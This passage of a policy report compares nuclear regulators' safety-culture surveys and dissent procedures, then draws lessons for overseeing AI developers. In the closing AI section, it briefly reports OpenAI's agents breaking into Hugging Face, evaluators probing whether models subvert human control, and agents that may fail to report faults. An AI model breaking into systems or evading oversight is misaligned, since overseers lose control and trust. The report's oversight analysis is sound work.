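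| Who reads the results | The operator and its workforce; REGDOC-2.1.2 does not require a report to the regulator | The NRC, if an order or request covers the results; sometimes the public | Managers, then the workforce |

So the NRC learns more from the few assessments it demands, while the CNSC makes sure that every plant covered by its requirement has one.

How soon a scheduled assessment finds a problem depends on the interval and on how good the assessment is. Suppose a department becomes afraid at a random moment, stays that way, and nobody notices except the assessors. If assessments are *T* years apart and each has a probability *p* of detecting the fear, the average delay is:

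*T*/2 + *T* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Interval | Average delay if every assessment detects the fear | Average delay if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
| 3 years, as in Canada's draft | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 5 years | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |

If an unreliable survey misses a problem, a five-year schedule could leave people afraid for most of a decade. Fixed schedules are also poorly suited to catching problems that develop suddenly. The operators at Watts Bar lost confidence after managers introduced stricter discipline in June 2015, and the NRC sent its letter about nine months later. An assessment held every five years, on a date unrelated to those events, would have had only a 15 percent chance of falling in those nine months.

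The CNSC partly deals with this by advising operators to carry out extra assessments after a change of owner or structure, or when they begin work such as refurbishment or decommissioning. This is relevant to Darlington, which has been refurbishing its reactors, and to neighbouring Pickering, which permanently shut two of its own in 2024. But the advice is only guidance, so an operator can wait for the five-year deadline.

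The American cases offer mixed evidence on whether regular assessments find problems earlier. At Watts Bar, TVA's regular surveys showed the decline more than two years before the NRC's letter. But at Arkansas Nuclear One, Entergy's leaders did not recognise the decline in time, even though the industry expected plants to assess their culture every two years.

Comparing Canada with the United States would not easily settle the question. Canada had 16 reactors running at four sites in 2024, and a plant that follows the minimum schedule produces only two assessments in a decade. The countries also differ in many ways besides their rules on safety culture. A researcher would need to know when each Canadian assessment took place, what problems it found, and when the same problems were discovered by other means. Operators hold most of that information, and REGDOC-2.1.2 does not require them to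 publish it.

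## The NRC's surveys of its own staff

The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently of its managers, has commissioned surveys of NRC staff since 1998. The surveys include questions about whether employees feel able to disagree with their managers about nuclear safety. An inspector or reviewer who is afraid to object can let a fault through, just as a frightened plant worker can. Canada's nuclear regulator, by contrast, had no formal way of assessing its own safety culture until after 2016.

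### The inspector general's surveys

One contractor has run all seven rounds, though mergers have changed its name from International Survey Research to Willis Towers Watson. For the latest round, the firm held 13 interviews and four focus groups to decide what to ask, then invited all permanent staff to answer 80 questions in February 2020 (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). The questions covered 13 subjects, including management, training, workload, organisational change and the agency's procedures for handling dissent. The firm compared the answers with earlier rounds and with norms for US employers in general and for research and development organisations. Neither norm is for safety regulators, so a score near the norm does not mean that staff are as frank as a regulator needs them to be.

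The inspector general commissions the NRC's survey, whereas managers at Watts Bar commissioned the survey in which staff rated them. But the firm that runs the NRC's survey also held workshops to help the agency's leaders respond to the results, using its own planning software. The Millstone contract ruled out that kind of follow-on work.

The inspector general publishes the results, sometimes in great detail. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Safety Culture & Climate Survey* (1998) has 63 volumes, most of them about a single office, division or job group. Four contain no results because too few people responded. In 2020 the firm did not report separately on groups of fewer than ten.

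An internal study from January 2018, which the agency released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), brings together the main results on speaking up until 2015. The table adds the 2020 round:

| Round | Staff invited | Response rate | Results on speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 3,013 | 56% | 45% thought it was safe to speak up at the NRC |
| 2002 | 2,868 | 53% | 37% thought the truth could go up the chain of command without fear of reprisal |
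| 2005 | 3,206 | 71% | – |
| 2009 | 3,935 | 87% | No significant difference from 2015 on either question |
| 2012 | 3,755 | 79% | 57% thought their managers tried to detect and prevent retaliation |
| 2015 | 3,670 | 70% | 77% on safety of speaking up, 64% on the chain of command, 49% on preventing retaliation |
| 2020 | 2,802 | 76% | Scores fell in all 12 comparable subjects, significantly in nine |

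Staff became much more confident between 1998 and 2009, though the two earliest surveys reached only slightly more than half of the staff. Progress then stopped, and in 2015 few employees thought the agency had taken significant action on the previous survey.

The declines in 2020 were the largest between any two rounds of the survey. The agency was shrinking and reorganising, and the share of staff who thought management's decisions were consistent with the NRC's mission fell by 13 percentage points. Scores for the dissent procedures fell less than most, but fewer than half the answers about them were favourable. Many of the other answers may have been "don't know", since few employees use the procedures.

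Some of the lowest scores came from people who deal directly with plants. Resident inspectors scored more than ten points below the agency average on management and on organisational change. The Office of Enforcement, which ran the NRC's dissent procedures, was one of the two least positive offices. Senior executives were much more positive than the agency as a whole on every subject. The firm considered this gap typical of employers, but the consultants at Davis-Besse had found a similar gap unusual for a nuclear plant.

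The seventh survey, which the NRC had expected in 2018, took place in 2020 and appears to be the last one published. The surveys had been three to five years apart, and more than six years have now passed since the 2020 survey, so the series may have ended.

A survey that the federal government runs across its agencies fills part of the gap. The NRC added a question to it about whether staff could raise concerns or different opinions without fear of negative consequences. In 2017, 69 percent said yes and 17 percent said no, a slight improvement on 2016. The NRC's *Employee Satisfaction Surveys* web page lists survey reports for every year from 2011 to 2023 but none for later years.

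### Two formal routes for dissent

The NRC encourages staff to settle disagreements informally with colleagues and supervisors. If that fails, they have two formal options, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). They can file a non-concurrence while the NRC is still reviewing a position, or a differing professional opinion to challenge a decision the agency has already made.

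The NRC usually asks several people and offices to agree to a document, or "concur", before issuing it. Someone who disagrees can file a non-concurrence explaining why, including on documents about administrative matters. Managers have to summarise the objection in their own words, and the employee reviews and signs the summary before the case goes further. The Region III office used this procedure to object to part of the 2026 inspection changes.

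A non-concurrence can lead to changes in a document before anyone outside the agency relies on it. An employee who files a differing professional opinion is asking managers to reopen a decision they may have defended in public, and resolving the opinion can take years. In both cases, the employee's managers generally know who is objecting.

In the 2015 survey, about 62 percent of respondents said they would be willing to use these procedures. About 15 percent said they would not, and 82 percent of those, or roughly 12 percent of all respondents, gave fear of negative consequences as a reason. About a third thought that using either procedure harmed an employee's career, and about half did not know. These figures are still better than those from a 1994 survey on differing professional opinions, in which only 25 percent considered the climate for using them favourable and one respondent called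 filing such an objection "suicidal to your career".

### The 2018 study of reprisal

Renee Pedersen, who managed both procedures for many years, wrote the January 2018 study shortly before she retired. After the 2015 surveys, the NRC's leaders had asked the Office of Enforcement for ways to reduce fear of reprisal. Pedersen reviewed the agency's surveys, policies and training, and worked with a group from several offices and the staff union.

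She also drew on anonymous, voluntary surveys of people who had filed objections. The first, in 2013, went to people whose non-concurrences had closed since 2007 or whose differing professional opinions had closed since 2005. The second, in 2016, covered cases closed from 2014 to 2016. Both surveys asked about consequences such as a poor appraisal, a reassignment, exclusion from meetings or a "cold shoulder" from colleagues. Many respondents believed that objecting had harmed them in some way.

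A 2010 audit by the inspector general found several employees whose appraisal scores fell immediately after they filed a non-concurrence. The auditors could not show that the objections caused the lower scores. Pedersen found only about five formal reports of reprisal in the previous three years, but no office was responsible for counting them. She thought employees might also stay silent because the NRC could refer a complaint to the managers it was about.

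The NRC had fewer safeguards for its own dissenters than it recommended to plants. Its policy covered harassment on grounds such as race, sex and disability, but not harassment over a safety concern. Its training had told staff that the Energy Reorganization Act, which protects plant workers from retaliation, also protected them, but the NRC removed this in 2017 because the law was unsettled. The general whistleblower laws for federal employees still protected NRC staff.

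Pedersen made nine proposals, including that the NRC ask all staff whether they had suffered reprisal, adopt a policy against it, and set up a panel to review proposed personnel actions for signs of retaliation. The agency had suggested such reviews to its licensees in 2005. Several members of her group thought a new policy and panel were unnecessary or inappropriate.

### What the NRC withheld

David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists requested the study in February 2018. In April the NRC refused to release any of it, saying it was part of the agency's internal deliberations. In June the agency released most of it, but withheld the response rates and answers of people who had filed objections. It said that few people had received the surveys and that some of their identities might be public, so the figures could reveal what individuals had said.

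A confidential source had already given Lochbaum an uncensored copy of the page on differing professional opinions. He published it with his argument about the study, *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018). He inferred from figures of 11 and 22 percent in the 2013 results that nine people had responded. Eighteen is also possible, but less likely. In 2016 every figure was 0 or 100 percent, so there may have been only one respondent.

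Lochbaum called the NRC's privacy argument "bogus" because the survey was anonymous and the page named nobody. The argument was stronger than he acknowledged for the 2016 figures, because unanimous answers reveal what each respondent said and the NRC publishes some of these objections with the employee's agreement. It is weaker for 2013, when respondents gave different answers. The NRC also did not mention privacy when it withheld the whole study in April.

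### Whether the NRC was a chilled workplace

Lochbaum relies on the NRC's own definitions, under which a workplace is chilled if several people merely perceive that it discourages or punishes dissent. All the respondents on the uncensored page for 2016 reported a negative consequence, so at least one person felt this way. Lochbaum conceded that the page alone could not prove more than that, but said several people who had filed objections had privately told him the same. He also pointed to the 2015 survey of the whole agency, in which 20 percent of respondents had heard of someone who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view in the past year.

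According to the NRC, the study's data did not "conclusively identify" a chilled work environment or widespread reprisal, but showed room for improvement. The answers from people who had filed objections were perceptions, not proven cases, and the agency warned against using them to judge the workplace as a whole. A working group assessed the proposals, and the NRC's executive director responded in a memorandum in June 2018.

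The agency was right about the small surveys. If two out of nine people report a poor appraisal, the share is 22 percent, but even with a random sample the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 60 percent. This sample was also not random, because its members had chosen to file an objection and then to answer a survey about it. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, and people who were still afraid may have been less likely to. The surveys show that some dissenters felt punished and suggest which kinds of treatment the NRC should investigate, but they cannot establish what share of dissenters suffered reprisal. They also did not cover employees who were too afraid to object in the first place.

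The surveys of the whole staff give Lochbaum stronger evidence. Pedersen concluded from them that about 20 percent of employees believed speaking up could lead to reprisal. If that share held among the people who answered in 2015, about 500 of them believed this, easily enough to meet the NRC's definition of a chilled workplace. She also reports that the NRC had historically considered that a plant's managers might need to act when at least 20 percent of its employees indicated fear of retaliation, which is about the share she found at the NRC itself.

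This definition is so broad, though, that almost any large employer would meet it. Fear was also more common at Watts Bar in 2016, where nearly half the staff whom inspectors interviewed thought they might face retaliation. Parts of the NRC can fairly be called "chilled," but an average for the whole agency cannot identify which parts, whereas the NRC's letters to plants usually name the department affected. The figures did justify asking staff directly about reprisal, as Pedersen proposed.

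Lochbaum added that in every year but one since he joined the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1996, more NRC employees had contacted him than workers from all US nuclear plants combined. The plants employ far more people than the NRC, but NRC staff were more likely to know of him, so the number who contacted him is a poor measure of how afraid either group was.

### Pressure for speed in 2025 and 2026

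In the 2019 interviews for the inspector general's survey, some NRC leaders said that fear of reprisal had been the main concern in the past, but that tighter schedules might now cause more disagreements about safety. Schedules have since become much tighter. Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 calls for new regulations and faster licensing, with decisions due within 18 months. The NRC's inspector general listed reform of the agency's rules "while ensuring regulatory integrity" first among the agency's challenges for fiscal year 2026.

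The NRC is also revising employees' performance plans to "align staff behavior with agency goals". This could help if the plans reward people for raising well-founded objections. If they mainly reward meeting deadlines, a reviewer could get a lower rating for an objection that delays a licence, and the agency would have trouble telling retaliation from ordinary performance management.

Former NRC officials discussed the dissent procedures at a workshop in June 2025. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think-tank that favours faster licensing of new reactors, published their views in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025). Participants strongly supported the procedures, and a former branch chief thought that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without them. But others complained that differing professional opinions could take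 years and divert people from more important work, and one blamed managers who "aren't technical enough to quash staff".

Lutz and Cole recommend narrowing each objection at the start, resolving more of them without escalation, and matching the effort to the issue's importance for safety. They also want managers to confirm with the employee that they have summarised a differing professional opinion accurately, as they already must for a non-concurrence. That would be an easy improvement. Matching effort to importance is riskier, because the employee and the managers may disagree about how important the issue is, and managers who decide at the outset that it is minor may have settled the dispute before examining it.

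The workshop probably reflected managers' experience of dissent better than that of the people who dissent. Of the 26 former positions listed for its contributors, 15 were commissioner, executive director, office director or regional administrator, and only one was engineer.

Nuclear News reported that the NRC revised its procedures in March 2026 to greatly reduce the time each objection takes. Mike King, the executive director, said that open debate produced "a better, more defensible, more technically rigorous decision". Faster answers could make staff more willing to object, since a reply that arrives years later is of little use. But a shorter process could give them less time to gather evidence. To find out which has happened, the NRC would need to ask people who have used the new procedure, as it asked users of the earlier one in 2013 and 2016. It would also need to ask people who considered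 using the new procedure but did not.

The workforce was changing at the same time. Valve Magazine (2026), a trade publication, reported in February that the NRC aimed to reorganise by the end of September. King said the reorganisation would give staff "much-needed stability and certainty". GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published on 28 September 2026, describes it as recently completed. GAO found the agency had lost about 500 staff, net of new hires, between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the NRC new powers over hiring and pay, but it had used only one, to award bonuses to 18 people.

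In the NRC's exit surveys from 2014 to early 2017, only 7 percent of departing staff who responded said fear of reprisal had influenced their decision, so retirements are not evidence of fear. But losing experienced people could still make dissent rarer, because a new reviewer may lack the knowledge or standing to challenge a manager. It would also make the next survey harder to interpret, because the longest-serving employees were among the most positive in 2020. Scores could fall because those employees have left, even if the views of the remaining staff have not changed.

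Before the order, the agency's ranking as an employer had already fallen from first among medium-sized federal agencies (2007 to 2010) to 23rd out of 26 (2023). But that ranking measures general engagement, and there appear to be no published survey results from 2025 or 2026 on whether NRC staff feel free to object.

Staff objections could provide another kind of evidence. In a letter sent on 18 September 2026 and published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur gave the NRC 15 days to hand over staff objections to its work under the executive order, which covers 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents. The files would show what staff objected to and how managers answered, which no survey can, but the number of objections would be as ambiguous as a count of allegations at a plant.

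### The regulator's results and the plants'

The NRC is more open about surveys of its own staff than most plants are about theirs, since plant owners can usually keep survey reports private. The NRC's inspector general can publish results even when they embarrass NRC managers.

Because the NRC's results are public, Lochbaum could hold the agency to the standard it applied to plants. Nobody outside the industry could do the same for most plants, or check whether the NRC treats plants with similar scores alike. The NRC can also look worse than the companies it oversees merely because its bad results are easier to find.

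Publishing survey results has not been enough to make the NRC act on them or keep surveying its staff. The 2015 results were public, yet scores fell in the next survey. Pedersen's study, which examined reprisal most directly, became public only after a records request that was initially refused. The last published survey dates from 2020, so NRC employees and the public have no comparable figures for the years in which the agency has been rewriting its rules.

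## What the nuclear record offers those who oversee AI developers

Like workers at a nuclear plant, engineers at the companies that build the most advanced AI models may know that a safety test has a flaw, or that nobody reads the alerts from a monitoring system, months before a regulator hears of it. In late 2026 no AI regulator had anything like the NRC's combination of allegations, random interviews and chilling effect letters. But European guidance mentions staff surveys, California protects some whistleblowers, and two developers have agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

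### The staff survey in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those serious enough to harm society as a whole. Most of these companies have signed a voluntary code that explains how, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It commits signatories to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of what would indicate one. One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks", know which channels to use and understand the company's risk framework. Others are that staff can challenge decisions, that they use internal reporting channels and get a proper response, and that the company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks.

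These indicators cover most of the topics the NRC suggested for surveys in RIS 2005-18. But they are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a company can honour the commitment without surveying anyone. The passage does not specify who should run a survey, which staff it should cover or what result would count as bad. Signatories do have to keep records of how they manage risk and show them on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The AI Office could probably obtain any survey results that way.

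The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the passage on surveys. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Following the code helps a company show that it obeys the Act, but isn't conclusive evidence. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now demand information, require measures to reduce risk, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and ask it to restrict or withdraw a model. The European Commission says the office still prefers to start with technical discussions and may use these powers if discussion isn't enough.

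### What the American state laws protect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the NRC's ban on retaliation. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

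This protection is much narrower than the one for nuclear workers, which applies whether or not their concern has merit. SB 53 may not protect an AI engineer outside the safety teams who thinks a test was sloppy. The law also doesn't require a company to find out whether its staff are afraid, so fear that involves no violation, like that at the University of Missouri's reactor, could go undetected.

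Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028. Auditors could interview staff about whether they feel able to raise safety concerns, and would have good reason to, since a safety procedure does little good if people are afraid to report that it has failed. But they might instead spend most of the audit comparing documents, depending on how they interpret their task.

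### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", citing supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

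OpenAI announced its programme the following month in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models. The other two have published their terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

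| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models and its safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
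| Company's control over the report | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

None of these scopes mentions whether staff are willing to speak up. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, since anyone checking whether a company follows its safety practices will probably talk to the people who carry them out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. That is a good argument for examining the work environment too, but Apollo's four questions for OpenAI are all about models.

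One of Apollo's terms would make a study of fear very difficult. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This term is sensible for technical facts, because an engineer may misremember how a test worked, but the main evidence of fear is what employees say. If twelve researchers told Apollo that they were afraid of their director, OpenAI could decline to attest to their account. Apollo could then disclose the refusal, but might be unable to establish the finding independently.

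Redactions have already limited what METR can publish. Under older terms Anthropic could veto METR's reviews, though it redacted nothing from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. In November, Anthropic let METR share the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason would not apply to most survey results, since a competitor gains nothing useful from learning that a team distrusts its manager. Developers could therefore agree in advance that their redaction rights do not cover such results.

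### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, two days after its president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside evaluators. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers dispute this. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been a contact for evaluators investigating how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), uses the case to argue that voluntary oversight lets a company share only what it wants.

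People who help AI whistleblowers co-wrote the article, and the public facts do not establish who is right. An agency like the NRC could look into the work environment without deciding that, because a chilling effect depends on what the remaining staff believe. It could ask OpenAI how it had explained the dismissals, then interview a random sample of the researchers' colleagues. A review of proposed dismissals, like the one in TVA's 2009 order, would be useful at any company that asks its staff to speak openly to evaluators and also punishes them for sharing too much.

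### Bank examiners or plant inspectors

Developers' proposals borrow more from banking than from nuclear power. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges the ties, and shares a research centre with some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar relationships would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

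OpenAI's programme has drawn a different complaint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the assessments because OpenAI allowed them voluntarily.

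The nuclear cases suggest that both criticisms are fair but incomplete. Millstone's owner paid Little Harbor, but an NRC order protected the consultants' access and reporting. An AI evaluator with excellent staff and full access can still lack that protection. On 15 December, Anthropic plans to publish a proposal for what governments could do to help such evaluators, covering who funds them, what they can see and how they stay independent. A legal right to interview staff privately would be a valuable addition.

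Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Staff at a nuclear plant, by contrast, can compare a valve with its specification.

Where experts have no agreed test, some nuclear methods are harder to copy, but the case for finding out whether staff can disagree is stronger, because a doubtful researcher's objection may be the best warning available. It is also harder to judge whether managers were wrong to overrule that objection. The NRC's procedures for its own staff may be a better model than its allegation programme, because they deal with differences of professional judgement. An AI developer could let any reviewer attach a signed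 objection to the decision to release a model, and require managers to answer it in writing.

### Allegations and public letters

Allegations about nuclear plants are useful partly because the NRC can send inspectors who understand the plant, and partly because it oversees enough sites to notice an unusual number of complaints at one of them. A state attorney general who receives a report from an AI researcher may need outside experts to understand it, and half a dozen leading developers are too few to provide a meaningful median for comparing complaint counts. A regulator could still compare each company's internal reports with the complaints that reach outsiders, as the NRC suggested its licensees do.

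Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle. A researcher who describes a problem in a training run may reveal valuable secrets, which gives the company a plausible reason to punish the disclosure, whereas a welder can usually describe a bad weld without revealing anything a competitor would want. Staff may also hold shares whose value would fall if their complaint delayed a product. But skilled AI researchers can often find another job quickly, so they may have less to fear than a contract pipefitter who depends on the next plant outage for work. Some will leave instead of raising their concerns, so the company won't hear them.

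The public letter is the NRC tool that needs the least new law. The AI Office could write to a developer without finding a violation, as the NRC did with Holtec. But the NRC bases its letters on interviews with people its inspectors choose. An AI regulator that relied on press reports or a few complaints would have trouble showing that a whole team was afraid to raise concerns.

### Binding orders without a licence

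The NRC's confirmatory orders depended on violations that gave companies a reason to negotiate. Similarly, under Article 93 of the AI Act, if a developer in formal discussions offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A company facing action over a serious incident could offer an independent assessment of its work environment as one of these commitments, much as NIST agreed to three such assessments after fuel melted in its reactor.

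The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. According to Koch and his co-authors, OpenAI kept at least one incident involving its agents quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. If the AI Office found that a developer had broken a reporting duty, it could ask who inside the company knew and why nobody reported the incident. The cause might be a poor procedure, a manager's decision or fear, and only fear would justify a long programme of surveys. The Commission would also need to show that the assessment would help reduce a systemic risk, which is easier to argue because the code already treats risk culture as part of managing such risks.

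The White House accord offers nothing comparable. President Trump called its commitments "morally binding", so a company that breaks one risks embarrassment but no legal penalty. Wolf Creek's plan was also voluntary, but the company needed the NRC's licence to operate.

Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers need no licence to train a model, and no regulator has to approve its release. Those who oversee them therefore lack the strongest leverage in the nuclear record, the NRC's control over when Millstone could restart. The AI Office can ask a company to withdraw a model, but it would need serious grounds, and fear among staff would hardly be enough by itself.

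The nearest equivalent to a reactor restart is an AI company returning to full speed after choosing to slow down. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents. A company could promise not to speed up again until outsiders had interviewed its safety staff and reported to the board. But it could drop the promise if a rival got ahead, a worry reactor owners never had. Staff who wanted the slowdown to end would also have a reason to give reassuring answers, as Millstone's employees did.

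### Surveying an AI laboratory

An independent survey would be the easiest nuclear practice to copy. It needs no licence and no agreed theory of AI risk, and the companies could start next month. The nuclear questionnaires would need rewriting, though. At Watts Bar, staff who would report a "nuclear safety concern" kept quiet about faulty procedures that could affect safety. The code's phrase "concerns about systemic risks" could cause the same problem, because an engineer with doubts about one test may not think of them as a concern about systemic risk. More concrete questions would help, for example:

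- Do you know anyone whose standing suffered after they questioned a test result or a release date?
- In the past six months, have you decided not to write down a safety concern because of who might read it?
- Could you tell an outside evaluator about a weakness in a safety test without worrying about your job?

Teams are small and people change jobs often, so the survey should invite everyone who works on safety, testing and monitoring, as well as staff who left in the past year. Those who left may be franker, provided the company releases them in writing from any confidentiality terms that would stop them from answering. Some will have a grievance, so the assessor should report former staff's answers separately.

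Anonymity may be harder to protect at an AI developer than at a power plant. The developer holds years of its employees' internal messages, and a good language model could help identify the author of an anonymous comment by its style. The outside firm should therefore keep the original comments to itself and give managers only paraphrases. The code requires larger signatories to have an executive who monitors risk management and does not also run research or product development. That executive could commission the survey, which would be better than letting research managers commission one about themselves, but the firm should still send its full report to the board and the regulator.

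### Benchmarks for half a dozen companies

Industry rankings like Synergy's work best with many plants. Among the 63 sites in INPO's survey, passing one other site changed a plant's percentile by less than two points. With six AI developers, passing one changes it by 20 points, so a company could drop from the middle to near the bottom because one rival's survey scores rose after a good training day.

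A shared questionnaire would still help a regulator compare the same kind of team at different companies. It would also keep a developer from losing the trend by changing survey firms after a bad result, as TVA did. The code's signatories already have a joint task force, chaired by the AI Office, that could agree on the wording. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has made a related point about technical evaluations, which EconoTimes reports are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. The companies may resist publishing their scores while they compete for the same researchers, but they could send the scores to the AI Office in confidence.

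### Work that no staff survey reaches

AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, do a growing share of the work at AI developers. At a nuclear plant, the person who does a job is usually the first to notice that something is wrong with it. If an agent writes the code or runs the test, there may be no person in that position, and a survey of the remaining staff would not reveal this. A company can instruct its agents to report faults, but if they don't, the cause lies in their training or instructions, and better managers will not fix it. Apollo, METR and Transluce are better equipped to study such failures than a safety culture consultant.

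Agents also change which employees matter most. The people who review monitoring alerts and can stop a training run have a role much like that of licensed reactor operators. Outsiders should find out whether these people can stop a run without their managers' approval and what happened to the last person who did. There may be very few of them. If five people share the alerts equally and one is afraid to report bad news to managers, a fifth of the warnings could go no further, even if the rest of the company gives excellent survey answers.
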